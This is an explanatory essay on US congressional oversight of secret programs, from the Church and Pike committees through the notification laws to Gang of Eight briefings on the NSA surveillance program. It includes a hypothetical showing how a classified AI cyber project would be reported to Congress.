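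MKULTRA was a CIA research program on controlling human behavior that began in 1953. CIA officers gave LSD and other drugs to people who did not know they were part of an experiment. In 1963 the agency's inspector general questioned the morality of the tests and how little anyone supervised them. The CIA then suspended the testing of unwitting people, although Richard Helms, who ran its secret operations, argued for continuing it. The agency destroyed the MKULTRA files in early 1973, so the committee had to rely partly on testimony to establish that the tests had not resumed. The committee also investigated a stock of shellfish poison that CIA officers had kept after Nixon ordered the government to destroy such toxins.

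The Family Jewels covered both the mail opening and the drug tests. At least four legislators had known about the collection since 1973, and one had read it. The public and the rest of Congress learned the details only after newspaper reports forced an investigation.

### What the committee said about Congress

The committee blamed Congress as well as presidents, attorneys general and the agencies. It found that Congress had the authority to restrain domestic intelligence through laws, budgets and committees, but until recently had "not effectively asserted its responsibilities". No statute defined what the agencies could investigate at home or how they could use informants. In 1968 Congress set rules for wiretaps but left an exception for whatever power presidents might claim over domestic security.

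Some legislators had known a good deal about the FBI's methods. Every year the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, defended his budget before a House Appropriations subcommittee. In 1958 he told its members that the FBI had an "intensive program" to disrupt the Communist Party. Later he described informants who provoked quarrels at meetings, propaganda mailed anonymously, and tricks such as getting the owner of a hall to cancel a booking at the last minute. In 1966 he said the FBI was also disrupting the Ku Klux Klan. An FBI official who attended several of these sessions recalled "no critical comment". The Church Committee concluded that Hoover had apparently told the subcommittee more about these methods than he told the Justice Department or the White House.

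The subcommittee therefore had access to at least the outline, and it controlled the FBI's money. Neither restrained the FBI, because the subcommittee's members approved of what they heard or did not care to ask more. In 1971 a television interviewer asked the chairman, John Rooney, whether it was proper for the FBI to have given him information from wiretaps on Martin Luther King. Rooney replied, "Why not?" Other members of Congress pushed the executive branch to go further, and in 1967 the Justice Department received about fifty letters a week from them demanding that it jail people such as the Black activist Stokely Carmichael.

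The effect of Senator Long's inquiry was less clear. According to an FBI memorandum, he promised not to embarrass the FBI and agreed not to call its officials as witnesses. But Hoover stopped bugging King's hotel rooms in January 1966, while his staff were still trying to head off the inquiry. The committee thought fear of the inquiry might explain this, although a change in the Justice Department's legal position might also explain it. If Long's inquiry did have an effect, it was through the threat of a public hearing.

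The committee found that many abuses ended only after Congress or the press exposed them or threatened to. The FBI shut down its disruption campaigns in April 1971, after press reports about them. The Army cut back its files on civilian protesters in 1970, when press reports led two congressional committees to schedule hearings. Internal review sometimes worked, as with the drug tests and the drug watch list, but the committee judged that the agencies could not "be left to police themselves". It called public disclosure the most effective way to end or reform improper operations, but overseers who must keep everything secret cannot disclose what they find.

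The Church Committee found that intelligence agencies had made important contributions to national security. It also found that the CIA had generally responded to direction from the executive, although Church had earlier compared the agency to a rogue elephant. This weakens the idea that control by an elected president is enough, because presidents and attorneys general had given vague orders to investigate "subversive" people, asked for political gossip, and failed to inquire when they saw signs of trouble. Some programs were hidden from them, but others continued because they wanted the results.

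### Dissent and the charge of lasting damage

Two of the committee's Republicans, Vice Chairman John Tower and Barry Goldwater, refused to sign the final report. They wrote separately that some of the proposed restrictions would hamper legitimate intelligence work. Goldwater had also opposed publishing the committee's earlier report on assassination plots. CIA officials worried that the disclosures would supply enemies with anti-American propaganda for years.

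A harsher accusation was that the inquiry got people killed. In December 1975 gunmen murdered Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, and critics blamed the investigations. But the press, not the committee, had identified Welch before his death. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some former officials argued that the inquiry had made the CIA too timid to recruit spies among dangerous people. But Snider notes that the committee did not look deeply into spying abroad or into the CIA's analysis. His account of the joint congressional inquiry into the attacks points to other problems. The joint inquiry found that the CIA had put few analysts on al-Qaeda, and that the intelligence agencies had never produced a formal estimate of the threat the group posed inside the United States.

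There is little evidence here that the committee's published findings did serious harm. Even Colby, who complained after his first hearing that senators had treated him like a criminal, later called the final report "comprehensive and serious". The charge can't be ruled out entirely, because fear of another investigation could have made officers cautious, and nobody records the operations they decided not to propose.

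### The House inquiry and its suppressed report

The House had a harder time. In February 1975 it gave its own investigation to Lucien Nedzi. In June the *New York Times* revealed that Colby had told him about the Family Jewels in 1973. His fellow Democrats revolted, and in July the House started again with a new committee under Otis Pike of New York. *The Pike Committee Investigations and the CIA* (Haines, 1998) gives a detailed account of what followed. Haines was the CIA's chief historian and relied heavily on its officials' memories, but he did not simply defend the agency.

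Pike came closer than Church to testing whether intelligence programs were any good. He asked what intelligence cost, whether it worked and who controlled it. He told Colby that he had looked for the CIA in the index of the federal budget and had not found it. His committee concluded that foreign intelligence cost three or four times what Congress had been told. It also compared intelligence forecasts with events. Before the 1973 Middle East war, for example, analysts had decided that Egypt's preparations were only an exercise.

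Pike refused to make an agreement about documents like the one the CIA had reached with the Senate, and insisted that his committee could declassify papers on its own. In September 1975 it released part of a CIA summary about the Middle East that included the words "and greater communications security". The CIA and the White House objected that these words revealed an ability to monitor Egyptian communications. Haines points out that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had already leaked the same information to two authors. Ford nevertheless cut off the committee's access to all classified documents and forbade officials to testify. He relented two weeks later, after Pike agreed that the president would settle any further disputes over release.

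In January 1976 Pike's committee gave the CIA one day to comment on a 338-page draft report. Pike maintained that his agreement with Ford did not cover the final report, and the committee decided to publish it. On January 29 the House voted 246 to 124 to withhold the report until the president certified that it would not harm intelligence work. "The House just voted not to release a document it had not read", Pike said. The journalist Daniel Schorr obtained a copy and gave it to the *Village Voice*, a New York newspaper, which printed it in February. A House investigation failed to find out who had leaked it.

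Pike's combative manner probably cost him allies, and the leak made it easier to dismiss his work. But Haines considers Pike's recommendations sensible. They included audits of the CIA by the General Accounting Office, publication of each intelligence agency's total budget, and a permanent intelligence committee. Pike also thought better of the CIA after the hearings than before, having found that it often warned against risky operations that the White House then ordered.

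### Two permanent committees

Church called creating a permanent intelligence committee his panel's most important recommendation. The Senate created one on May 19, 1976, by 72 votes to 22. The committee had exclusive oversight of the CIA within the Senate and authority over most intelligence budgets, although Armed Services kept control of money for tactical military intelligence. The Senate's resolution asked agencies to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", but this expectation did not bind the executive, unlike the same words in the atomic energy law.

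The committee's design reflected some lessons from the old arrangements. Senators could serve no more than eight years, so that they would not grow too close to the agencies. The majority party would have only one more seat than the minority, and neither of the committee's two leaders could also lead a major standing committee. Within two years the committee had 50 staff. Goldwater, who had refused to sign Church's report, became its first vice chairman.

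After the Pike Committee's inquiry, the House took longer than the Senate to set up its own intelligence committee, approving it in July 1977 by 227 votes to 171. The committee had nine Democrats and four Republicans, and some members voted no because they thought this split unfair. Some liberal Democrats feared a return to oversight by a secretive few. The CIA continued to withhold some information. The Senate committee's staff agreed that the agency could protect the identities of its spies, and in 1978 the House committee accepted general descriptions of the CIA's work with foreign intelligence services that omitted the services' names and what the CIA was doing with them.

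## Whom must the executive tell about a secret program today?

Several laws govern what the executive must tell Congress about secret programs. Which rules apply depends on whether a program legally counts as an intelligence activity, a covert action or a special access program, and on which department runs it. Each category has its own recipients and deadlines, so the officials who choose the category also choose, within limits, who in Congress hears about the program.

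### Intelligence activities

In 1980 Congress turned the Senate's request to be kept "fully and currently informed" into a legal duty, and it rewrote the law in 1991. The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* require the president to ensure that both intelligence committees are kept fully and currently informed of intelligence activities, including any "significant anticipated" one. The committees should hear of important plans before agencies carry them out, but the agencies don't need their approval and can go ahead over their objections.

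A companion section of the U.S. Code, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, places a similar duty on agency heads and on the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the agencies. They must report significant plans and failures in writing and give either committee whatever it requests for its work, including the legal basis for an activity. But these duties apply only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". This leaves room for argument over the most sensitive programs. An agency could read the phrase as permission to withhold them, but the general provisions bar it from using the act as authority to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure.

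Neither section defines "significant", but the agencies' own rule does. That rule is *Congressional Notification*, Directive 112 of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), revised in 2017. It makes each agency's head responsible for deciding whether an event is reportable. Its examples include activities likely to have a major effect on national security, new collection techniques that depart sharply from earlier ones, and large purchases of interest to Congress. When in doubt, an agency should notify Congress.

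Once the head of an agency has made a "final determination" that something is reportable, the agency has 14 days to send written notice. The directive sets no fixed deadline for reaching that determination. An agency could take six months to decide, send notice within two weeks, and still meet the 14-day limit, though it would have trouble arguing that it had kept anyone "currently" informed. Under a separate rule, an agency's top lawyer must report new interpretations of the law within 30 days after the agency starts acting on them.

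The notice is usually just a letter. An internal NSA explanation in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive* describes a letter that the agency's director or head of legislative affairs signs and sends to the intelligence and appropriations committees.

For some sensitive programs, the executive tells only the chair and the senior minority member of each intelligence committee, a group known as the Gang of Four. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), this practice has no basis in statute or in either committee's rules. Members have reportedly accepted it when the executive worries about leaks.

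Congress has been stricter about controlled access programs, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to the Pentagon's special access programs. Since 2022, an agency head has had to notify the intelligence committees, the appropriations committees and four party leaders before establishing one. The Director of National Intelligence must also brief them on every such program at least twice a year. In December 2024 Congress barred agencies from spending money on a new program before giving notice. It also required notice before an agency moves a capability out of a controlled access program, for example into a Pentagon special access program. Without that rule, an agency could have moved a project away from the legislators asking about it. Agencies can still move a capability before giving notice if they need to deal with an urgent counterintelligence problem or keep access during a reorganization.

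### Covert action and the lessons of Iran-Contra

Covert action has the most demanding documentation requirements. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must make a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the president can decide first, but officials must record the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours. The finding must name every agency with a significant part in the action and disclose any plan to use outsiders, such as a foreign government or a private donor. It cannot approve anything illegal or anything that has already happened, and agencies cannot spend money on a covert action without a finding.

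Much of this detail is a response to the Iran-Contra affair. The Reagan administration secretly sold missiles to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua whom Congress had barred it from arming. The CIA had helped with one shipment in November 1985 before any finding existed, and President Reagan signed one afterward to authorize it. On January 17, 1986, he signed another authorizing further transfers. Congress learned of the sales only in November 1986, from the press.

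The secret arming of Iran shows the risk of relying on informal agreements. The CIA's director, William Casey, had already signed one with leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee about reporting covert actions, which should have ensured that Congress was told. In 1986 he signed an addendum promising advance notice whenever the government was about to supply significant military equipment for the first time in an ongoing operation. The Congressional Research Service (2006) notes that he reportedly signed it several months after the January finding, when the government was already arming Iran.

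In 1991 Congress banned retroactive findings and required the disclosures about other agencies and outsiders. It also set out three ways to report a finding:

- Normally, the president reports it to both intelligence committees as soon as possible after approval and before the action begins.
- If the president decides that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential to limit access, the report can go to the Gang of Eight alone: the Speaker, the House minority leader, the two Senate party leaders, and the top two members of each intelligence committee. The president may add other congressional leaders.
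- If the president tells nobody in advance, the committees must hear "in a timely fashion", with an explanation for the delay.

The law does not define "timely" as a number of days. The 1980 law used the same word, and the Reagan administration relied on it to defend more than nine months of silence about Iran.

Congress tightened the Gang of Eight exception in 2010. The president must now give written reasons for restricting a finding and, within 180 days, either open it to all members of both committees or submit a new statement of why that is still impossible. Each new statement starts another 180 days, so the president can renew a restriction indefinitely. The other committee members must still learn that a restricted finding exists and receive a general description of it.

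### Special access programs

The military develops many of its most secret weapons and aircraft as special access programs, and reports them to the defense committees instead of the intelligence committees. Under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon cannot start a special access program until it has notified the defense committees and waited 30 days. During that time, the committees can object, ask questions and threaten the program's budget, but they cannot veto the program.

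The law also provides for two annual reports. One, due by March 1, describes each program and gives its milestones, past costs and estimated costs for the next several years. The other, due by February 1, justifies each new program and identifies existing programs with similar technology or missions, which would help a committee catch duplication. But according to a note in the Code, a 2016 law ended both requirements on December 31, 2021. Unless a later law revived them, the 30-day notice is the strongest duty left in the section, and the committees have to get the other information through the budget process. The section also requires 14 days' warning before the Pentagon changes a program's classification or makes secret details public.

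In a waived special access program, the Secretary of Defense leaves certain information out of these reports after deciding, case by case, that including it would harm national security. The secretary must still give that information, with a justification, to the chair and ranking member of each defense committee. The waiver power covers only the contents of the reports, not the 30-day notice, so on a plain reading the committees must be told of even a waived program before it starts. But the section does not specify what the notice must contain, and a code name with a one-line description might be enough.

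The Pentagon also restricts some information through "alternative compensatory control measures", a lighter system for work that needs extra protection but not a full special access program. Legislators in the 1980s and 1990s might have worried that officials would use such a label to avoid reporting. Congress now requires annual reports on these programs similar to those for special access programs, due on the same dates and with the same information about costs.

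The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that builds and maintains nuclear warheads, has its own version of the rules. Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*, it reports to the defense committees by February 1 and must give them 30 days' notice before starting a new program. But its administrator can waive the notice, the wait, and the requirements for what reports contain. In that case, only the committees' leaders are sure to receive the information.

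A U.S. Code section covers special access programs elsewhere in the government, including the rest of the Energy Department but not the intelligence agencies. Notices go to party leaders, the committees that authorize and fund the department involved, and the main government oversight committee in each chamber. Here too, a waiver lets the department omit information, but it has little effect because the department must still give that information to the same committees.

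Congress has also tried to cover secret programs outside these laws. Any part of the federal government not subject to them must notify congressional leaders 30 days before starting such a program and, under another section of the U.S. Code, cannot spend money on it until it has briefed those leaders.

### Cyber operations and the choice of category

Two agencies can run nearly the same operation but have to notify different legislators at different times. Suppose the United States wants to disable a foreign computer network and hide its role. If the CIA does this as a covert action, the president must sign a finding and normally report it to the intelligence committees beforehand. If the military does it under its own authority, the defense committees may learn of it only afterward.

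The difference comes from an exception for "traditional military activities," which do not count as covert action. In 2018 Congress placed clandestine military cyber operations in that category. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress did this partly to give the military more room to act in cyberspace without the heavier oversight that covert action brings. The Pentagon had complained that officials had wasted years arguing over which rules applied, and the bill's negotiators agreed.

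Congress added reporting duties for the military. The Secretary of Defense must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive cyber operation, roughly one meant to have a medium or high impact on a foreign target outside acknowledged hostilities. The same deadline applies to the use of a cyber weapon approved under international law. Officials also brief the committees every quarter on all offensive cyber operations and on significant defensive ones. The committees therefore receive a lot of information, but most of it arrives too late for legislators to prevent anything.

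The same problem arises outside cyberspace. The military can label reconnaissance and other early work as preparation for a possible operation, and so avoid the notice rules for covert action. In 2009 a House report on that year's intelligence bill criticized the Pentagon for using this label "where the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation might one day exist". Such work often escaped oversight by the intelligence committees, and the defense committees could hardly oversee intelligence gathering outside their jurisdiction.

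Overlapping membership reduces the problem a little. The rules reserve some seats on each intelligence committee for members of the defense committees, though these members may not be free to pass on what they learn.

### One AI program on each route

Suppose the government decides to train a frontier AI model that can find and exploit weaknesses in foreign computer networks, and classifies the project. The table shows how the main reporting routes would apply to it. The deadlines come from the laws and the directive. The headcounts are estimates based on approximate committee sizes in 2025 and 2026, adjusted for people who sit on more than one committee.

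| Who runs it, and how | Who is entitled to know | Rough number | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency, ordinary program | Both intelligence committees | 45 | Before it starts, if the agency head judges it significant; written notice within 14 days of that judgment |
| Intelligence agency, controlled access program | Intelligence and appropriations committees, four party leaders | 130 | Before the agency establishes it |
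| Pentagon, ordinary special access program | Defense committees | 170 | At least 30 days before it starts |
| Pentagon, waived special access program | Defense committees for its existence, their leaders for the withheld details | 170 for its existence, 8 to 12 for the details | At least 30 days before it starts for its existence; no separate date for the details |
| Energy Department, nuclear weapons agency | Defense committees, or only their leaders after a waiver | 170, or 8 | At least 30 days before it starts, unless waived |
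| Energy Department, elsewhere | Party leaders, authorizing and appropriations committees, two oversight committees | More than 200 | At least 30 days before it starts |

The larger numbers are probably too high, because the laws mostly name committees, and a committee can leave a secret program to a subcommittee or a few cleared staff. The appropriations committees, for instance, normally handle military spending through their defense subcommittees, which have fewer than 40 members in total. The number for a waived program ranges from 8 to 12, depending on whether the leaders of those subcommittees count separately from the leaders of the full committees. The Pentagon's law lists the subcommittees by name, which suggests that they do.

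An intelligence agency would have the most discretion. A training run that cost billions of dollars would almost certainly meet the directive's standard for a significant activity, but the agency's head would make that judgment. The agency might also follow custom and tell only the Gang of Four. That would be harder if it ran the project as a controlled access program, because the 2022 law requires notice to whole committees. It might still share the most sensitive details, such as what the model could do, with only a smaller group.

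Training the model would probably not be a covert action, since building a tool does not by itself influence conditions abroad. Secretly using it to shut down another country's power stations could be. The president would then need to sign a finding, and could share it with only the Gang of Eight. So about 45 legislators might know that the model existed, while only eight knew about the attack. If the military used the model instead, the defense committees might be told within 48 hours of the attack, and the intelligence committees might have no right to a separate notice.

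The Energy Department is the hardest case to predict, because either its weapons laboratories or its civilian ones might host the project. The department would have to report a special access program at a civilian laboratory to the widest group of all, including committees that do not normally deal with secret weapons. If it moved the same work into the nuclear weapons agency, it could be required to tell only eight people. The department's intelligence office would come under the intelligence rules instead.

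Congress could get less notice of a less secret program. The 30-day rules apply only to special access programs, so they would not cover an ordinary Top Secret project at the Pentagon. Congress would still have to fund the project, but a committee might see only a line for it in a classified budget.

All these rules also require notice at points that made more sense for aircraft and warheads, namely when a program starts, when its classification changes or when an agency uses it in a particular way. Only the broad duty to keep the intelligence committees "currently" informed, and perhaps the directive's examples about changes in capability, would clearly cover a model that unexpectedly learned to do something dangerous halfway through its training. The Pentagon's special access law has no equivalent provision. An AI program could therefore comply with that law while the committees knew only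 what its managers had expected the model to do.

### Recent disputes and new rules on AI

The most public disputes over notice in 2025 and 2026 concerned military operations. After American bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Democrats in the Gang of Eight complained that the administration had told Republican leaders first. After American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the administration could not notify Congress in advance of that kind of mission. The statutes on sensitive military operations mostly require notice after the fact, so these were largely arguments about custom and Congress's power over war. They still matter for secret technology because much of the notice system depends on presidents choosing to tell both parties more than the law requires.

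Congress has begun to write rules for intelligence agencies' use of AI, but has been slower to require reports about it. The intelligence part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) includes four sections on AI. They require agencies to track how well their AI systems perform, including on safety and lawfulness, the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk, and the NSA to develop guidance on protecting AI from foreign theft. None requires anyone to send the results to Congress. Elsewhere, the act repeals a list of reporting requirements, including one for briefings on advanced microchips for AI.

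The military sections follow a similar pattern. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a new Pentagon team that will set standards for testing AI models, and a committee that will study advanced AI and shape the department's strategy. Both are internal bodies, and Congress must know what to ask for before it can ask to see their work.

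Congress wrote a much stricter rule for the CIA's power to intercept drones over certain sites. The agency must report on its use of this power every 90 days. It must also keep an updated list of the designated areas available to Congress, and if it misses the deadline for an update, it loses the power until it complies. A similar rule for AI could stop a training run automatically when a report was late, so legislators would not have to discover the problem and win a budget fight.

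The Senate Intelligence Committee has proposed a more direct duty to report on AI. According to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to send the intelligence committees recurring reports on any novel use of AI before agencies deploy it. The bill would also require a review of how agencies use AI in choosing targets for lethal attacks. Because the recurring reports would be tied to deployment, an agency might spend months training a new model, and learn what it could do, before this duty applied.

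## What can a Gang of Eight briefing achieve?

In the most sensitive cases, the executive tells only a handful of legislators about a secret program. The example with the fullest public record is the surveillance program that President George W. Bush secretly authorized on October 4, 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks. The NSA ran it until early 2007. Before the *New York Times* revealed it in December 2005, the administration had briefed about 15 of the 535 members of Congress.

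Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the government ordinarily needed an order from a special court to intercept communications inside the United States for intelligence purposes. Bush let the NSA intercept calls and emails into or out of the country without one if it had reason to believe that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an allied group. The program also collected telephone and internet records in bulk. Bush renewed it about every 45 days.

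### From four members to fifteen

The first briefing, on October 25, 2001, was for the top two members of each intelligence committee, according to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a joint review by the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of five agencies. *Congress told 30 times about NSA programs* (2006), a USA Today article, reports that one of those members, Nancy Pelosi, had written to the NSA two weeks earlier with concerns about the president's authority to wiretap. The NSA Inspector General's *NSA IG Report*, a 2009 working draft that leaked in 2013, says that the agency's director, Michael Hayden, wanted to keep Congress informed but needed White House approval for each member.

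By June 2002 the NSA had cleared more than 500 people for the program, including six legislators. The two newcomers, Daniel Inouye and Ted Stevens, led the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee. Jay Rockefeller and Jane Harman, the new senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, appear in the briefing records from January 2003, although Rockefeller's staff told UPI that his first briefing was in July. The full Gang of Eight met only once before the disclosure, in March 2004, so most of the 17 briefings before the disclosure were in practice for the Gang of Four.

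The law probably required the administration to inform more members of Congress. Cumming (2006) observed in *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence Activities*, a Congressional Research Service memorandum, that the program looked like intelligence collection, not covert action, so telling only a few leaders appeared inconsistent with the law. The administration could reply that it had to protect sources and methods, and that committee leaders had accepted such briefings before.

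### What the members understood

Bob Graham, who attended the first briefing as chairman of the Senate committee, remembered hearing about changes in international surveillance that seemed "fairly mechanical". He did not recall anyone telling him that the NSA would spy on people in the United States. Senate Democratic leaders Tom Daschle and Harry Reid told reporters that officials had left out important details, according to CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan* (2005). Hayden insisted in HuffPost's *Bush's Secret Spy Programs* (2009) that he had made sure members understood the program's scope. He also told the NSA's inspector general that briefings lasted as long as the members wanted.

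All these recollections date from after the disclosure, when the Democrats had a motive to remember little and Hayden had a motive to remember being frank. But some Republicans complained too. In 2006 Arlen Specter, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that even the Gang of Eight "gets very little information", as he knew from having belonged to it in the 1990s. Peter Hoekstra, the House Intelligence chairman and a supporter of the program, protested that year about other secret activities the administration had not disclosed. According to In These Times' *House Republican Peeved That Bush Has Kept Additional Programs Secret*, he wrote that Congress should not have to "play Twenty Questions".

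Harman gave the most specific account, quoted at length in emptywheel's *Jane Harman v. Jello Jay* (2008), a post on a national security blog. Officials assured her that the program was legal and that the Justice Department's most senior officials fully reviewed it every 45 to 60 days. It did not occur to her, she wrote, that the administration was bypassing FISA. On December 17, 2005, the day after the *Times* story, she finally felt free to call an outside lawyer, a former general counsel of the CIA. After almost three years of briefings, she got her first hint of a problem from that call.

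Harman was defending herself against a reporter's charge that she had changed her mind only when the program became public. Lederman (2008), in *Is There Any Way to Fix Legislative Oversight of Intelligence Operations?*, found her story plausible. The emptywheel post is more skeptical because, by Pelosi's account, the leaders discussed the Justice Department's objections in March 2004, which should have made Harman wonder.

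The legal review she had relied on was much weaker than it sounded. Until 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who knew about the program. Even his supervisor did not know. The department's inspector general called this "extraordinary and inappropriate" and found that Yoo's analysis was, at the least, factually flawed. Attorney General John Ashcroft later wrote that he had misunderstood some of the activities he was certifying.

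Telephone and internet companies got better legal advice than members of Congress did. According to the NSA draft, one company's top lawyer asked for a written opinion from the attorney general in June 2003 and received a letter that August asserting that the program was legal. Two other companies had their own lawyers consider the NSA's requests and then declined to help. Harman, by contrast, had still not seen the Justice Department's legal memoranda in 2008.

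### Rockefeller's letter and Roberts's reply

On July 17, 2003, after a briefing that troubled him, Rockefeller wrote Cheney a letter by hand. He explained that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, since he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities. They reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to find terrorists by searching large databases. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the Senate committee's secure rooms as proof that he had written it. He released the letter in December 2005, after Bush had confirmed the program's existence.

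The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, sharply criticized Rockefeller. In a statement reported by The Washington Times (2005), he said that a senator has "significant tools" for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Roberts argued that Rockefeller could have raised his concerns with him or with the other members who knew. He remembered no objection from Rockefeller at their many joint briefings, and said that Rockefeller had told Cheney he supported the program as recently as two weeks before.

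They disagree partly about what Rockefeller was free to do. Harman complained in 2006 that members at such briefings could not take notes, seek legal advice or talk to committee colleagues. But Cumming found no statute that stopped committee leaders from sharing what they heard with other committee members, or that governed whether cleared staff could receive it. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* (2009) describes a later Congressional Research Service study that reached the same conclusion and found that leaders had sometimes told their full committees about Gang of Four briefings.

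The restrictions were therefore mostly a custom that the executive insisted on and members accepted. The committees' own rules gave every member access to all papers the committee received, though a spoken briefing without notes produces none. When Congress created the Gang of Eight procedure in 1980, its sponsors expected the eight leaders to decide when to inform the full committees, and the committees to write rules for this. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) found no sign of such rules in either committee.

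### The tools a briefed member had

Rockefeller did use one of his tools by objecting directly, as did Pelosi in a classified letter to the administration. Neither objection is known to have changed the program. Hayden told the inspectors general that in all his briefings nobody suggested that the NSA should stop. This is consistent with Rockefeller's letter, in which he withheld his endorsement but did not ask for a halt.

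Cutting off the money would have required votes from members of Congress who did not know what they were voting on. The Congressional Research Service makes the same point about covert actions. The Gang of Eight could urge the intelligence committees not to refill the CIA fund that pays for covert actions, but would first have to tell the committees what the money was for. Inouye and Stevens were better placed to question the NSA's budget, and the agency answered inquiries from both, but the program continued.

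The day after Rockefeller wrote his letter, the Senate voted unanimously to block funding for Total Information Awareness. Senators could do this because they knew about the project and could argue over it in public. Rockefeller suspected that the secret program was similar, but he could not tell the other senators.

He could also have asked for a closed session of the Senate, which takes only a motion and a second. Reid used this procedure in November 2005 to force a discussion of prewar intelligence on Iraq. A closed session on the NSA program would have shared the secret with up to 100 senators, most of whom the White House had refused to brief, and alerted reporters that something was wrong. A senator unsure of his own understanding would have needed great courage or anger to request one.

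A member could more easily have refused further briefings. The member would have learned less, but the administration would have lost some political protection. After the disclosure, Bush defended the program partly by pointing out that his officials had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times. That defense would have sounded weaker if one of those leaders had stopped attending in protest, but none is known to have done so.

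Roberts himself later used the confirmation process, one of a senator's strongest tools, to press for a briefing of his full committee. The White House had resisted briefing the full committees for five months after the disclosure. Harman said Cheney "turned me down flat" when she asked him for a full briefing. In March 2006 the Senate committee rejected Rockefeller's proposal for a thorough review, and he blamed its Republicans in *Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Reaction to Senate Intelligence Committee Action Today* (2006). After Bush nominated Hayden to lead the CIA, Roberts insisted that every member of his committee hear about the program before the confirmation hearing, according to his office's release, *Senator Roberts Convinces White House to Allow Full Intelligence Committee to be Briefed* (2006). Officials briefed both full committees on May 17, the day before the hearing. "It's a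 shame that it took an endangered nomination to make this happen", Harman told Fox News in *Intel Panels Hear From NSA Director* (2006).

Roberts was right that senators had tools, but this tool depended on a vacancy and on a chairman from the president's party, and a minority member in 2003 had neither.

### The meeting of March 10, 2004

The administration directly sought the leaders' support at least once. Two Justice Department lawyers who had joined the program in 2003, Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin, had concluded that some of its activities lacked legal support. James Comey, who was acting as attorney general while Ashcroft was in the hospital, refused to certify those activities. On March 10, 2004, with his authorization of the program about to expire, Bush told Cheney to call in the Gang of Eight. The White House invited nobody from the Justice Department, so the leaders heard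 about its objections only from officials who wanted to override them.

Alberto Gonzales, who was White House counsel at the time of the briefing, testified in 2007 that the "consensus in the room" was to continue the activities, at least for the time being, and that the leaders had rejected emergency legislation. Pelosi, Rockefeller and Daschle all denied that there had been a consensus, and Rockefeller called the testimony "untruthful". But Pelosi's spokesman said that she had dissented and supported Comey, and that she did not dispute that most of those present favored continuing. *Is This Why Congress Folded on FISA* (emptywheel, 2008) quotes a press report in which another member of the group, speaking anonymously, backed Gonzales. Most of the eight probably agreed to continue, and at least one objected.

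The participants disagreed about what the meeting had covered. Gonzales testified that the legal dispute concerned other intelligence activities, not the interceptions that Bush later confirmed. CBS News' *Documents Contradict Gonzales Testimony* (2007) describes an official memo listing the meeting as a briefing on the interception program. Harman said there had only ever been one program, with several parts. The inspectors general's report supports Gonzales's account of what the legal dispute concerned, but the inspectors general did not interview the congressional leaders about who agreed to what. Gonzales's notes of the meeting recorded individual leaders' "thoughts and concerns".

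That evening Gonzales and Bush's chief of staff went to Ashcroft's hospital room and failed to get his signature. Bush renewed the program the next day anyway, with Gonzales certifying it. According to the NSA draft, Hayden decided that the NSA would continue without the attorney general's approval partly because the legislators he had briefed the day before supported continuing. The briefing had therefore made it easier for the agency to proceed against the Justice Department's advice. Hayden's reasoning also suggests that a clear refusal from all eight might have affected his decision.

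Officials inside the executive branch forced the change. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign, and within days Bush agreed to drop the activities that the Justice Department considered legally unsupported. The NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk on March 26. In July the surveillance court restored essentially the same power, with some limits on its use.

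### The case for telling so few

Congress created the Gang of Eight procedure because presidents would otherwise sometimes tell no one in Congress. In 1980 President Carter tried to rescue American hostages in Iran without first informing the intelligence committees. Birch Bayh, the Senate committee's chairman, suggested notifying a smaller group "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Eight leaders can also meet at short notice and put their concerns directly to the president or vice president. Harman recalled in an opinion article, reposted by Daily Kos (2009), that her briefings took place in the vice president's office or the White House Situation Room.

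The need for speed can justify limiting briefings on a rescue mission, but the NSA program lasted more than five years. Secrecy is a better argument for limiting briefings on it. Officials told Harman that terrorists would stop using the communications channels if they learned that the NSA could monitor them, and that this had happened before. Legislators may also have more reason than technicians to reveal a program they dislike. But by January 2007 the NSA had cleared 3,033 people, including 60 in Congress, so admitting both intelligence committees from the start would have added very little to the total. Congress's negotiators had already written in 1991 that a president who limited notice to the Gang of Eight should limit knowledge within the executive in the same way.

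It is also unclear whether wider knowledge would have ended the program. In 2008, after two and a half years of public argument, Congress passed a law that, according to the inspectors general, gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush's orders had given it under the acknowledged part of the program. Legislators might have voted the same way in 2001, but because the briefings were restricted, they had no chance to decide or to add conditions.

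### Reform in 2009 and 2010

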